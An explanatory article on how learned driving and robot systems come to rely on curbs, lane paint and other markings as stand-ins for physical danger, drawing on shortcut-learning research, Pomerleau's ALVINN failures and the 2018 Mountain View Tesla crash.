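# How learned driving and robot systems use curbs, lane paint and signs as stand-ins for physical danger

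## What it means to use a marking as a stand-in for danger

Automated vehicles and mobile robots must continually judge which ground ahead is safe to move onto. They operate in places that people have already marked for one another. Curbs line the road, paint separates opposing traffic, cones surround excavations, and stripes show where pedestrians cross. These markings are usually close to something that can hurt somebody, so a system that steers by them will avoid most dangers without having to recognise any of them. Such a system can fail where a danger is unmarked or a marking is misleading.

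A road runs along the top of a retaining wall, with a curb between it and a two-metre drop. The drop is a *hazard*, something that can do physical harm. Poles, deep water and people in the vehicle's path are also hazards. The curb is a *convention*, a human-made feature that shows people where to go or what to avoid. Lane lines, cones, signs and crosswalks are also conventions. A car that keeps away from the edge could be responding to the drop or to the curb. If it responds to the curb because curbs usually accompany drops, the curb is a *proxy cue*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training data and in ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. "Keep away from curbs" is a shortcut because it fails on a wall-top road that has no curb.

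The same object can be both a physical hazard and a conventional marking. A tall curb marks the edge of the road but can also burst a tyre, and a concrete barrier marks the edge of a lane but is also something a car can crash into. Whether a system uses such an object as a stand-in for danger depends on which property the system responds to.

### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its usual form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The paper treated as one phenomenon several problems that researchers had known for years under other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to signals unrelated to the sums). It also occurs in animals. One of their examples, passed on by a colleague, concerns rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze. The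 rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer do the task once the experimenters controlled for smell.

A toy experiment shows how a network can learn a stand-in for what it was meant to learn. Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, since they could be sorted by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule the researchers intended.

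Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how widely they work. Some fit only the training examples. Others also fit new examples from the same source, which is all that an ordinary test checks. Only a few still work when the source changes. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails when the source changes. For example, a network that has learned to detect grass can seem to recognise cows until it is shown a cow on a beach. A closer parallel to the curb is a network that appeared to detect pneumonia on X-rays. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to predict the disease fairly well.

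A network may learn to rely on the marking instead of the danger partly because the marking is easier to learn. The most common training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A curb is a good candidate because it is a continuous line with a regular shape that appears in the same part of the image every time, while a drop often appears in a camera image as little more than a change in what lies behind it.

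Geirhos and colleagues also propose not crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance just as well. The same caution ought to apply to blaming a shortcut for a failure, since a dirty lens could also cause a crash near an unmarked hazard.

### Learning to drive by copying

Many driving systems use *imitation learning*. Engineers record the views and actions of a human driver or an expert program, then train a network to produce the same action from the same view. They don't need to define danger, and they don't give the network the driver's reasons for braking.

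*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the risk of relying on a stand-in. A hypothetical network learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking and the light coincide almost perfectly, so the network can fit the recordings by learning to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The network drives better with the dashboard masked, even though it has less information.

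That failure depends on *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. The shift can come from the surroundings, as when a car moves to a city with fewer curbs. In imitation learning, some of it also comes from the system's own small errors, which carry it into positions that the human driver never recorded. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version. Human drivers act smoothly, so in the recordings the best guess for the next action is usually the last one. A network that learns to repeat its last action will stop correctly at a red light but stay stopped when the light turns green.

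Engineers often test a driving network on recordings held back from training, and such rules can go unnoticed in these tests. In a *closed-loop test*, the system drives on a track or in a simulator, so its own actions determine what it sees next. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another group's earlier experiment in a near-photorealistic driving game, where the two kinds of test ranked two networks in opposite order. A network that could see the car's recent path predicted held-back human driving better than one that could not (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.83 against 0.99). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average), though results varied widely between runs.

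### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers that follow are invented, to show how much a single score can conceal.

Suppose a town has 10,000 road segments. At 1,000 of them the edge is dangerous, and 980 of those have a curb. Of the 9,000 safe segments, 90 have a curb. A system that treats every edge with a curb as dangerous and every edge without one as safe is wrong about 20 dangerous edges and 90 safe ones, so it is right 98.9% of the time. In a second town with the same number of dangerous and safe segments, 90 safe segments again have curbs, but only 100 dangerous ones do. There the system misses 900 dangerous edges but is still right 90.1% of the time.

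| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous edge, curb | 980 | 100 |
| Dangerous edge, no curb | 20 | 900 |
| Safe edge, curb | 90 | 90 |
| Safe edge, no curb | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Accuracy of "curb means danger" | 98.9% | 90.1% |
| Dangerous edges caught | 98% | 10% |

Only a tenth of the edges in each town are dangerous, so a rule that calls every segment safe scores 90.0% without using any input. The curb rule's 90.1% in the second town is only a tenth of a percentage point higher, so the rule works much less well there than its score makes it seem.

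More testing in the first town would not have helped much. A random sample of 1,000 segments there contains about two dangerous edges without a curb, and two misses in a thousand could be mistaken for chance. Comparing the rule with a better system could also mislead. A rival that measures the ground itself might err on 3% of segments of every kind, in any town. In the first town it would score 97%, miss 30 dangerous edges to the curb rule's 20, and raise 270 false alarms to the curb rule's 90. An engineer should pick the curb rule on each of those figures, but they don't show that the rival would still miss only 30 dangerous edges in the second town.

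Testers can expose the rule by splitting the test into the four combinations of edge and curb and reporting the lowest accuracy among them, which researchers call *worst-group accuracy*. The curb rule scores 0% on this measure even in the first town, because it gets every uncurbed drop wrong. But testers must already suspect that the system relies on curbs to split the test this way.

### Where the research stands

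That catch is still the main practical obstacle. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for repairing image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. They made the conditions deliberately harsh: little data, a very strong link between the misleading feature and the right answer, and the same link in the data used to choose between models. The most consistent method adds altered versions of the training images that break the link. The other four need at least some images labelled for whether the misleading feature is present. People often cannot supply such labels at scale, and an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. There were also so few of the rare cases that choosing between repaired models became unreliable, as in the two-in-a-thousand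 problem.

Larger vision-language models do not necessarily rely less on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports tests of 194 publicly available models that match images to text. One test uses composite pictures of cars, in which a city car may appear on a country road beside a cow, so that both the background and the neighbouring object suggest the wrong answer. Larger models tended to be better at ordinary recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68), but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on the car pictures (0.05). Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ordinary recognition got 86%, 74% and 31% on their worst group of cars. The quality of the training data mattered more than size. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79% on their worst group of cars,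 against 54% for models trained on a raw web crawl of similar size. The models also differed in other ways, so filtering probably does not explain the whole 25-point gap.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network, so a shortcut can't be removed from just one place. Early layers mostly pick up the misleading feature, while deep layers mostly lose the feature that matters. Repairs would have to be designed for the particular dataset and architecture.

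For robots, the way people collect data bears much of the blame. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied a collection of more than a million robot recordings that many laboratories had pooled. Each laboratory films a few tasks from a few camera positions. Even if task and camera position are unrelated inside every laboratory's data, pooling relates them, because the camera position gives away the laboratory and the laboratory narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues derive the size of the effect for two datasets with nothing in common. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the link between relevant and irrelevant features is

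4 / (*V* + 4),

where *V* adds up the variety, in bits, of both sorts of feature within both datasets. With no variety at all the link is perfect. With three bits for each of the four quantities, roughly eight equally common values apiece, *V* is 12 and the link falls to a quarter. The same arithmetic would apply to a driving dataset that joined a hilly city with curbs everywhere to a flat one without them. The curb would give away the city, and the city would predict the drops.

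### How cue and hazard come apart

A hazard can exist without the marking that usually signals it. In 2024, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a utility pole that had no curb in front of it. The road may never have had the marking, snow may cover it, or the hazard may be newer than the road. In the worked example, the 20 edges, and later the 900, are hazards without markings.

A cue can also be present without the hazard. Cones sometimes stay on the verge after the crew has left, and a curb may border a level lawn. A system that relies on the cue then stops or swerves unnecessarily, which is less serious than hitting a pole but still dangerous on a fast road with traffic behind.

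The worst case is probably when a marking and a danger are both present and the marking misdirects the vehicle. Paint from an old road layout, for example, can lead a vehicle into new roadworks. A crosswalk correctly shows where many people cross, but a system may wrongly infer that nobody crosses elsewhere. Misleading markings are probably worse than missing ones because they give the system a reason to continue when it might otherwise have slowed down.

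### The intervention test

Watching a car avoid a curbed drop cannot settle what it responded to. Changing one thing in the scene can. Write *a*(*H*, *C*) for the action the system takes, where *H* is 1 if the hazard is there and 0 if it is not, and *C* does the same for the cue. Hold *H* fixed, remove *C*, and compare:

*a*(1, 1) with *a*(1, 0).

That is the drop with its curb against the same drop without it, in the same light and at the same speed. If the car keeps clear in one scene and drives on in the other, the curb was doing the work. Then run the reverse, keeping the curb and filling in the drop:

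*a*(1, 1) with *a*(0, 1).

Four simple systems would behave as follows.

| The system reacts to | Drop and curb | Drop only | Curb only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drop | avoids | avoids | drives on | drives on |
| the curb | avoids | drives on | avoids | drives on |
| either one | avoids | avoids | avoids | drives on |
| only both together | avoids | drives on | drives on | drives on |

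The bottom row shows why both comparisons are needed. A system that reacts only when a drop and a curb are both present changes its behaviour when the drop is filled in, so an engineer who ran only that test would conclude that the system can detect drops, even though it would ignore one without a curb. The system that reacts to either one is overcautious, but it is probably the best choice for most purposes.

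To test whether a system relies on a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue deliberately. Comparing curbed drops with uncurbed drops found on existing roads is not enough, because roads with uncurbed drops also tend to be darker, narrower and more rural. De Haan and colleagues use the standard notation *do*(*X*) to mean that an experimenter sets *X* rather than merely observing it. An experimenter who could switch the dashboard light on and off would soon see that it has no effect on the human driver's braking. Simulators make such edits easy, and in *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) used this principle to build a set of paired simulated routes. Erasing a curb from a photograph is riskier, because the erasure can leave traces that a network also reacts to.

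A version of the test for robot arms shows that models trained on the same data can differ in whether they learn a shortcut, so one has to test each model rather than rely on inspecting the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, worked with vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They trained each model on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then gave it the instruction for one task with the camera view from the other. A model that has learned the shortcut does the task that matches the view. Some models did this often, while a small one called SmolVLA, trained on identical data, never did. Replacing SmolVLA's image-and-language component with a different one generally led to worse results, and the component with the best general benchmark scores produced a robot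 that often followed the camera view and seldom the instruction.

### What happened when the curbs went

People have undergone something close to an intervention test on this cue. American cities cut ramps into the curbs at street corners so that wheelchair users could cross. The ramps removed the step down that blind pedestrians had used to tell that they were about to enter the street, but the traffic remained. The U.S. Access Board's research synthesis *Detectable Warnings* calls the down curb "the single reliable cue" to an intersecting street.

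Bentzen and Barlow (1995), in *Impact of Curb Ramps on the Safety of Persons Who Are Blind*, found that on 39% of 557 ramp approaches to unfamiliar streets, people travelling with a long cane failed to detect the street and stop before entering it. Jenness and Singer (2006) reviewed the study in *Visual Detection of Detectable Warning Materials by Pedestrians with Visual Impairments*, a report for the Federal Highway Administration. They put the share who walked into the street at 51% on ramps with a slope of four degrees or less. The participants approached only ramps and flush corners, so there is no matching figure for intact curbs, but people missed the street more often where the slope was gentler.

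Sauerburger (1993), in *What Cues do Blind People Use to Recognize a Street*, took ten of the participants round a test route and recorded what they used in place of the curb. They felt for changes of slope, listened for traffic, noticed where a building line ended, and grew alert near poles, because poles tend to stand near curbs. One cue was usually not enough, but a combination often was. The cues also failed in the ways proxies do. One skilled traveller, who relied on intersections sounding open, walked into a street beneath an overpass that blocked the sound. Another recognised a ramp and stopped, then touched grass growing in the street, took it for the sidewalk and went on. Fourteen times somebody mistook a driveway for a street, responding to the cue when the hazard was absent.

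Textured paving restores a cue that pedestrians lose when a curb is removed. The U.S. Access Board's *Detectable Warnings Update* (2014) describes the current design as a pattern of low domes that a cane or foot can detect, used where the walkway meets the road without a step. In one experiment reported in the Board's synthesis, observers watched videotapes of 70 people crossing and judged a higher proportion of crossings unsuccessful where the ramps had no domes. British guidance from 1998 required anyone who removed a curb at a recognised crossing point to install the textured surface. The United States suspended its own requirement for the surface on curb ramps in 1994. It was 2023 before the Board's guidelines for public streets required it wherever a pedestrian path meets a vehicular way.

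All of this changed the street but not the traveller. The comparison with machines is limited, because a blind pedestrian knows that the curb stands for traffic and looks for other evidence when it is missing, while a network that has learned only the curb has no other way to detect the danger.

### Why rely on conventions at all

A good system attends to markings as well as physical objects, because markings can carry information that the system cannot get in any other way, at least not in time. A "road closed" sign may refer to a collapsed bridge around the next bend, where no camera or laser can detect it. A cone may mark concrete that looks firm but is still wet. Lane lines let drivers predict one another, so a car that steered only by the shape of the tarmac would endanger drivers who follow the paint.

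Wen and colleagues keep the extra information in their networks' input because it can be useful. The background of a picture often helps identify the object, and an older video frame may show a pedestrian who has since passed behind a parked car. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also respond faster to an object in its expected surroundings, but their performance drops much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing.

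De Haan and colleagues propose to solve the dashboard-light problem in imitation learning by finding what causes the human driver's actions and making the network rely only on that. The network would then ignore the light, since no driver brakes because of it, but it would still use the lane line, because drivers do steer by it. A network that copied people perfectly, including their reasons, would therefore depend on markings as they do. At best, it would also copy what they do when the markings run out.

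### Learned, designed or disobeyed

When an automated vehicle has an accident near a marking, or where one is missing, there are three different possible explanations, and press reports tend to conflate them.

The system may have learned from data to rely on the marking, in which case nobody designed it to do so and the engineers may be surprised. Intervention tests are the best evidence of this reliance, and the way to fix it is to change the data or the training. For example, Gerigk and colleagues added a training step that makes the task harder to guess from the picture, to encourage reliance on the instruction, and this often eliminated the shortcut.

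Engineers may instead have built the reliance in as a rule. They may forbid the vehicle to cross a particular line in its map, which robotaxi developers call a *hard road edge*, or have it treat everything between the curbs as *drivable surface*, ground it may drive on. Such a rule can fail exactly where a learned one would, but the training data is not at fault, and engineers can fix the failure by changing the rule or the map. Evidence of such rules comes from code, maps and companies' regulatory filings.

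Alternatively, the vehicle may have disobeyed a convention that was present, as when a car drives through a row of cones. The car may have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and planned a path through them anyway. In either case, it did not rely on the cones too heavily. In the notation above, *a*(1, 1) and *a*(1, 0) are the same, and both are wrong. The remedy is to give the marking more weight, but that would make things worse for a system that already depends on markings.

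Comparing behaviour with and without the marking is enough to distinguish disobedience from reliance. Distinguishing learned from designed reliance is harder, because many vehicles combine the two: a trained network detects the curb, and a hand-written rule keeps the vehicle inside it. If the curb is removed, the car drives off the edge whether the reliance was learned or designed, so an observer needs the code, the map or the company's own account of what it changed to determine which it was.

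## ALVINN: a network that steered by painted lines, grass and a ditch

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was an early driving network, small enough for its designer to inspect connection by connection. Dean Pomerleau built it as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, where it steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab and later a more rugged successor. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), reports drives on bicycle paths, dirt roads, suburban streets and highways, at up to 55 miles per hour. He also recorded failures, several of which happened because the network had learned to steer by something other than the road.

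### Four minutes of watching

ALVINN received each camera image as a grid of 30 by 32 pixels. All 960 pixels fed four hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, for a total of 3,960 connections. Activity in the output units peaked around one direction and fell off on either side, and the van steered in the direction at the center of the peak.

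The image was grey, but Pomerleau computed the grey so as to favour blue, because pavement is bluer than grass or dirt. From a pixel's red, green and blue values he took

*p* = *B*/255 + *B*/(*R* + *G* + *B*).

The first term keeps some of the pixel's brightness. The second is the share of blue in its colour, which rises in shadow and so roughly cancels the darkening. Grass and yellow paint came out dark, and the road usually light.

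To train the network, a person drove for about four minutes. Every two and a half seconds, the onboard computers paired a new image with the person's steering direction, then adjusted the network's connections to bring its output closer to that direction. This was imitation learning, so nobody labelled the road, the paint or anything dangerous.

To show the network how to recover from its own errors, which the driver's recordings did not cover, Pomerleau made 14 altered copies of each image, as if the van had been up to 0.6 metres to one side and turned by up to six degrees. Each copy needed its own steering direction, an arc back to the point the driver had been heading for. If that point is a distance *l* ahead, and the van would miss it by *d* if it went straight on, the arc has radius

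*r* = (*l*² + *d*²) / 2*d*.

On a 100-metre test along a bicycle path, a network trained without the copies soon drove off the right-hand side, because its training had ended in a long right turn. A network trained with the copies and a store of 200 varied training images stayed on average within 3 centimetres of the centre line, with a standard deviation of about 15 centimetres.

### Inside the hidden units

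Pomerleau could print the 960 connections into a hidden unit as a picture, with light squares for pixels that excited the unit and dark squares for those that suppressed it. After the network trained on a single-lane road of constant width, one unit's picture showed a road-shaped patch on the left of the view, and that unit's outgoing connections favoured a sharp left turn. When the network trained on single-lane roads of varying width, it developed detectors for the road's edge instead.

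On a lined two-lane highway, the pictures had diagonal bands. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau identified these as detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line along the right edge. The network formed detectors for whatever in the image went along with the correct steering direction. On that highway this included the painted lines, although he had not programmed the network to look for them.

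The pictures were not always easy to read, so Pomerleau also ran a more exact test. He showed a trained network roads at many positions and angles, recorded each hidden unit's activity, and multiplied it by the strength of the unit's connection to the correct output. In one network, two of the four hidden units activated the output for the correct direction, and the other two suppressed outputs for wrong ones. Another network, trained without left turns, had unremarkable connection pictures, but the test showed that it strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

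Pomerleau's test is close to an intervention test, but he varied only the position and angle of the road, which he already knew ought to matter. A network that relied on something beside the road could have passed. Modern tests that delete a single cone or sign from a simulated scene use the same method, but they change the suspected cue itself.

### The smear

Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* (1998), a chapter for a handbook of neural network research, describes two of ALVINN's failures. One came from the altered copies of camera images. Shifting an image sideways left a gap along one edge, where the camera had recorded nothing. Pomerleau at first filled each missing pixel from the nearest patch of ground that the camera had recorded. Where a painted line ran off the edge of the image, this method smeared the paint sideways.

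The further the software had shifted the image, the longer the smear and the larger the steering correction. The network learned to work out the correction from the length of the smear, so it drove poorly on its own, when it was given unaltered camera images with no smears.

Lane lines and road edges mostly run parallel to the van's heading, so Pomerleau changed the method to fill the gap along that direction, so that lines continued across it. He then trained two networks on the same recordings, one with each method, and compared their steering with a person's on 100 unaltered images. The average error was 37% lower with the new method, at 2.2 units instead of 3.5, where one unit is the step between neighbouring steering outputs. The smear may not account for all of that difference, because the new method also gave the network more realistic lines to learn from.

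### The bridge

The software had produced the smear by accident, but the misleading cue on the highway was part of the scenery and worked for miles at a time. Pomerleau trained a network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway and let it drive. After about four miles, it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge of the road and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene.

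Pictures of the connections in a network trained the same way suggest why. Its strongest connections came from the upper corners of the image, and it made little use of the centre and bottom. Throughout training, the grass median had appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew as the van drifted left, so its size was a good indication of how far to steer right. On the bridge, a barrier took the place of the grass. By the same rule, the network would presumably steer left, towards the barrier, when the triangle was missing.

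In 32 of 180 test images, a guardrail stood on the left side of the road, and the network's average steering error on those images was more than double its average for the whole set. Pomerleau concluded that the network would have driven off the road there. The guardrail images were not edited copies of the grass images, so they may have differed in other ways, but the larger error is consistent with the connection pictures. Passing cars also made the network swerve towards or away from them, depending on how bright they were against the background, which suggests that it did not recognise cars as things to avoid.

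The bridge story is better known from an interview Pomerleau gave a quarter of a century later, in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), an article first published in *Nature*. In that account, the network was steering a Humvee through city streets in 1991, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel at the bridge. He found only after extensive testing with visual stimuli that the network had been using grassy roadsides as its guide. This is probably the same event that the thesis describes, but the thesis is the better authority on where it happened because it was written within about a year of it.

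### From grass to paint

Adding random noise to the training images is a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details. Pomerleau tried several amounts of noise, and every one made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane lines and left the large patch of grass as the only clear feature, so the network relied on the grass even more.

He had more success with noise in the shape of objects. Three out of four times it presented a training image, the software chose a spot, usually towards an upper corner. If there was a distinct feature there, such as the grass, it usually changed the feature's brightness. Otherwise it usually added a new patch, which could look much like a passing car. The driver's steering direction stayed the same, so the corners no longer predicted it reliably.

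With this training, the network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest. It crossed the bridge where its predecessor had failed and drove 21.2 miles without intervention, then a record for autonomous driving. The run ended when the road changed width.

After the repair, the connections from the upper corners had shrunk, and the network relied mainly on the painted line at the left edge of its lane instead of on grass. Paint is purely a convention, but it was the better guide because it continues across a bridge and grass does not. However, the network had learned only that the barrier was irrelevant to steering, not that it must avoid hitting it.

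Driving further during training might not have worked, even if the route had included a bridge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the grass reduces the steering error by half a unit on each of 99 ordinary images and adds 10 units on a single image of a bridge. Using the grass then lowers the total error by 39.5 units, so a network trained to minimise total error will keep using it. Pomerleau considered giving large errors extra weight, but some of the largest errors come from moments when the human driver's attention lapsed, and the network would learn to copy those lapses as well.

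His method also had a drawback, because he had to know beforehand that features at the side of the image are less reliable than those in the middle. That is a fair rule for an open highway, but in heavy traffic a car directly ahead can hide the lane lines, and he acknowledged that his noise did not model this.

### The ditch

The other failure in the handbook chapter happened on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. Pomerleau reports that the network learned the road easily and drove it well in the direction of training, but drove erratically in the other direction, swerving from side to side.

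Pomerleau examined the hidden units again. Because the road looked so much like the ground around it, the network had developed only weak road detectors and relied heavily on the position of the ditch. On the return trip the ditch was on the left, and the weak detectors were just enough to keep the van on the road, but not to hold it steady. On the paved bicycle path, a network trained in one direction could drive in the other, so reversing direction was not a problem in general. Pomerleau gives no measurements for the dirt road, so the evidence is his description of the drive and his reading of the hidden units.

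A ditch can wreck a van, but ALVINN used it only as a landmark, as it would have used a painted line. The network output only steering directions, and its training rewarded only agreement with the driver. It therefore had no way to register that one steering mistake would put the van a few centimetres off course and another would put it in the ditch. On the outward trip, nobody could have told whether the network had learned to avoid the ditch because ditches are dangerous. The difference became clear when the ditch was on the other side of the van, where a driver trying to avoid it would still have stayed clear but the network could no longer steer properly.

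In the curb example, a marking stands in for a drop, but ALVINN used a drop, the ditch, to locate the road. Filling in the ditch would have made the road safer, but the network would probably have driven worse on it.

Pomerleau deliberately used the same mechanism beside a railway, where the road was too indistinct to follow. He turned the camera towards the rails and drove parallel to them for about four minutes, and the network learned to keep the rails at a fixed place in the image. Its training did not distinguish the rails from the ditch.

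Lane lines are a convention for showing drivers where to go, while grass medians and ditches are seldom made for that purpose. ALVINN used all three, so it is good evidence that a network will adopt whatever feature predicts the driver's steering. It is weaker evidence about markings that stand in for danger, because paint was the only real convention it used, and steering by paint worked well.

### What the other remedies could fix

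Pomerleau's general lesson from the ditch was to train on a wide enough variety of scenes. Training on the dirt road in both directions would probably have stopped the swerving. It would not have taught the network that the ditch was dangerous, because a ditch on either side predicts steering equally well and the network could have learned a rule for each.

Pomerleau found it more efficient to train a separate network for each type of road than to train one for all of them. Each network could then learn quickly, but the system needed a way to choose between them. In one version described in the thesis, a person marked the places on a map where the road type changed, and the system switched networks when the van crossed a mark. The van completed a half-mile suburban route through three intersections and stopped a metre from its destination. This method handled known changes of road, like the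 one that ended the 21.2-mile run, but not false cues within one type of road. It also required a detailed map and an accurate position for the van.

Pomerleau also trained a network on images from a laser rangefinder, an early form of *lidar*, which measures distances to objects and so captures their shape directly. A person drove among trees and rubbish bins for about five minutes, going straight where possible and swerving where necessary, and the network learned to do the same. Under a simple rule, the road follower steered while the laser network's output was close to straight ahead, and the laser network took over when its output was a sharp turn.

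This was the only remedy that let physical obstacles affect the steering independently of what the road follower had learned. The van could follow a road by its edges or its paint and still swerve around a parked car. But the laser produced only two images a second, against 30 from the camera, so at 55 miles per hour the van would have travelled about 12 metres between laser images. The laser network had also learned by imitation, from obstacles that stand up from the ground, so it probably would not have recognised the ditch.

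## Mountain View, 2018: worn lane lines and a concrete barrier

A quarter of a century after ALVINN, which nobody had programmed to look for painted lines, carmakers were selling cars designed to steer by them, a feature the industry calls *lane centring*. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using this feature left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died. The crash is unusually well documented because the car's log survived, the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for almost two years, and a Tesla engineer later described the design under oath.

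### How a car of that period kept its lane

Tesla kept its software private, but anyone could inspect openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a paper on the security of such systems, sets out its design. A neural network takes in the front camera's image and outputs the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted path for the car. It also receives its own previous result, because lane lines rarely change shape much from one frame to the next. The software fits a smooth curve to each output and averages them into one target path. If *m* is the midpoint between the two lines and *p* is the predicted path, the target is roughly

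*wm* + (1 − *w*)*p*,

where the weight *w* grows with the network's confidence in the lines. A controller then works out the steering angle that will follow the target at the car's current speed. The network processes 20 images a second, according to *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022), so the target is never more than a moment old.

Engineers wrote the averaging rule and the controller, and only the network learned from data. Tesla's Autopilot seems to have been divided in a similar way. It combined Autosteer, which kept the car in the centre of its lane, with a cruise control that held the driver's chosen speed and slowed for slower vehicles ahead. The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla's Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024) quotes the Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak, who testified in a lawsuit over Huang's death: "If there are clearly marked lane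 lines, the system will follow the lane lines." Engineers had therefore chosen to make the car steer by lane lines, even if it had learned from data what those lines look like.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested five of these cars for *Reality check* (2018). If the cars could not detect the paint at low speed, or because the vehicle ahead blocked their view of it, they could use that vehicle as a guide. Some then followed it into an exit lane that the driver had not meant to take.

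### The last eight seconds

Huang was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane that continues along Highway 101. The lane to his left was an exit to State Route 85. Where the two lanes part, white lines enclose a paved triangle called a *gore*. The concrete barrier began inside this triangle. A crash attenuator, a cushion that telescopes to absorb an impact, covered the barrier's near end.

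The times below come from a set of NTSB slides, *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies* (Poland, 2022), and an account of the agency's findings, *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 64.3 mph | 228 m | The Tesla follows another vehicle, about 26 m behind it |
| 5.9 | 64.1 mph | 171 m | Autosteer steers 5.6 degrees left, and the car detects no hands on the wheel |
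| about 5 | – | – | Autosteer loses the lane lines and starts to follow lines leading left into the gore |
| 3.9 | 61.9 mph | 114 m | The car no longer detects a vehicle ahead and speeds up towards the set 75 mph |
| about 3.5 | – | – | Autosteer tracks both border lines of the gore, with the car nearly centred between them |
| 0 | 70.8 mph | 0 m | The car hits the attenuator |

The forward collision warning did not sound and the automatic brakes did not engage, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020). Huang did not brake or steer.

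The car still had room to stop when it began to accelerate. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), which is about a third of *g* for 61.9 mph and 114 metres. Four of the cars in the IIHS tests braked at 0.2 to 0.3 *g* in gentle, routine stops.

The attenuator was already useless because a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph. The Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the aorta. NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) attributes the difference in outcome between the two crashes largely to the attenuator, which spread the Prius's impact over a longer time. The highway patrol never reported the damage. Maintenance workers noticed it on 20 March, and their supervisor had them put out cones and a barricade until a replacement could be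 found. Two cones stood along the exit side of the gore on the day of the second crash, and investigators found the barricade lying on the ground just in front of the attenuator.

### Eleven earlier swerves

Huang's car had made the same mistake before. His family told investigators that it often steered towards the gore there and that he had complained about it to his wife and brother. The NTSB reviewed 15 days of the car's log and found one such event, described in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020). On 27 February, Autosteer turned the wheel six degrees towards the gore, and two seconds later 1.3 degrees away from it. Lawyers for the family later discussed Tesla data from a longer period in court. According to The Washington Post, the data showed 11 swerves at a similar location in the months before the crash. The car corrected itself in seven, and Huang had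 to intervene in the other four.

So many errors at one place are unlikely to come from a random fault. The car usually recovered, which suggests that the markings there were barely good enough, and that the light or the traffic could determine whether it recovered on a given morning.

Autopilot had similar trouble at other road splits. Slashdot's *Dashcam Video Shows Tesla Steering Toward Lane Divider* reports that another Model X owner, near Seattle, found that Autopilot sometimes pulled left at a carpool exit as if the space between the diverging lanes were a lane. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) describes a 2017 crash in Hayward, California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a lane divider. The institute's test drives suggested that Autopilot could misread lane markings and road seams at splits, and its engineers had seen similar problems in other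 makes.

The NTSB counted at least five strikes on the barrier's attenuator in the three years before Huang's crash, one of them fatal, and another followed two months after it. Presumably a human was steering in most of them, so the layout was probably hard for anyone to read. But people seldom steer toward the same barrier on repeated commutes.

### What the investigators could and could not establish

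The agency's staff could not pinpoint why the car steered left. They told its board that the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine in the cameras and the vehicle ahead. In later slides, Poland stated more firmly that the sensors could not recognise the poor markings on the right side of the gore. Tesla's lawyers called the line "faded and nearly obliterated".

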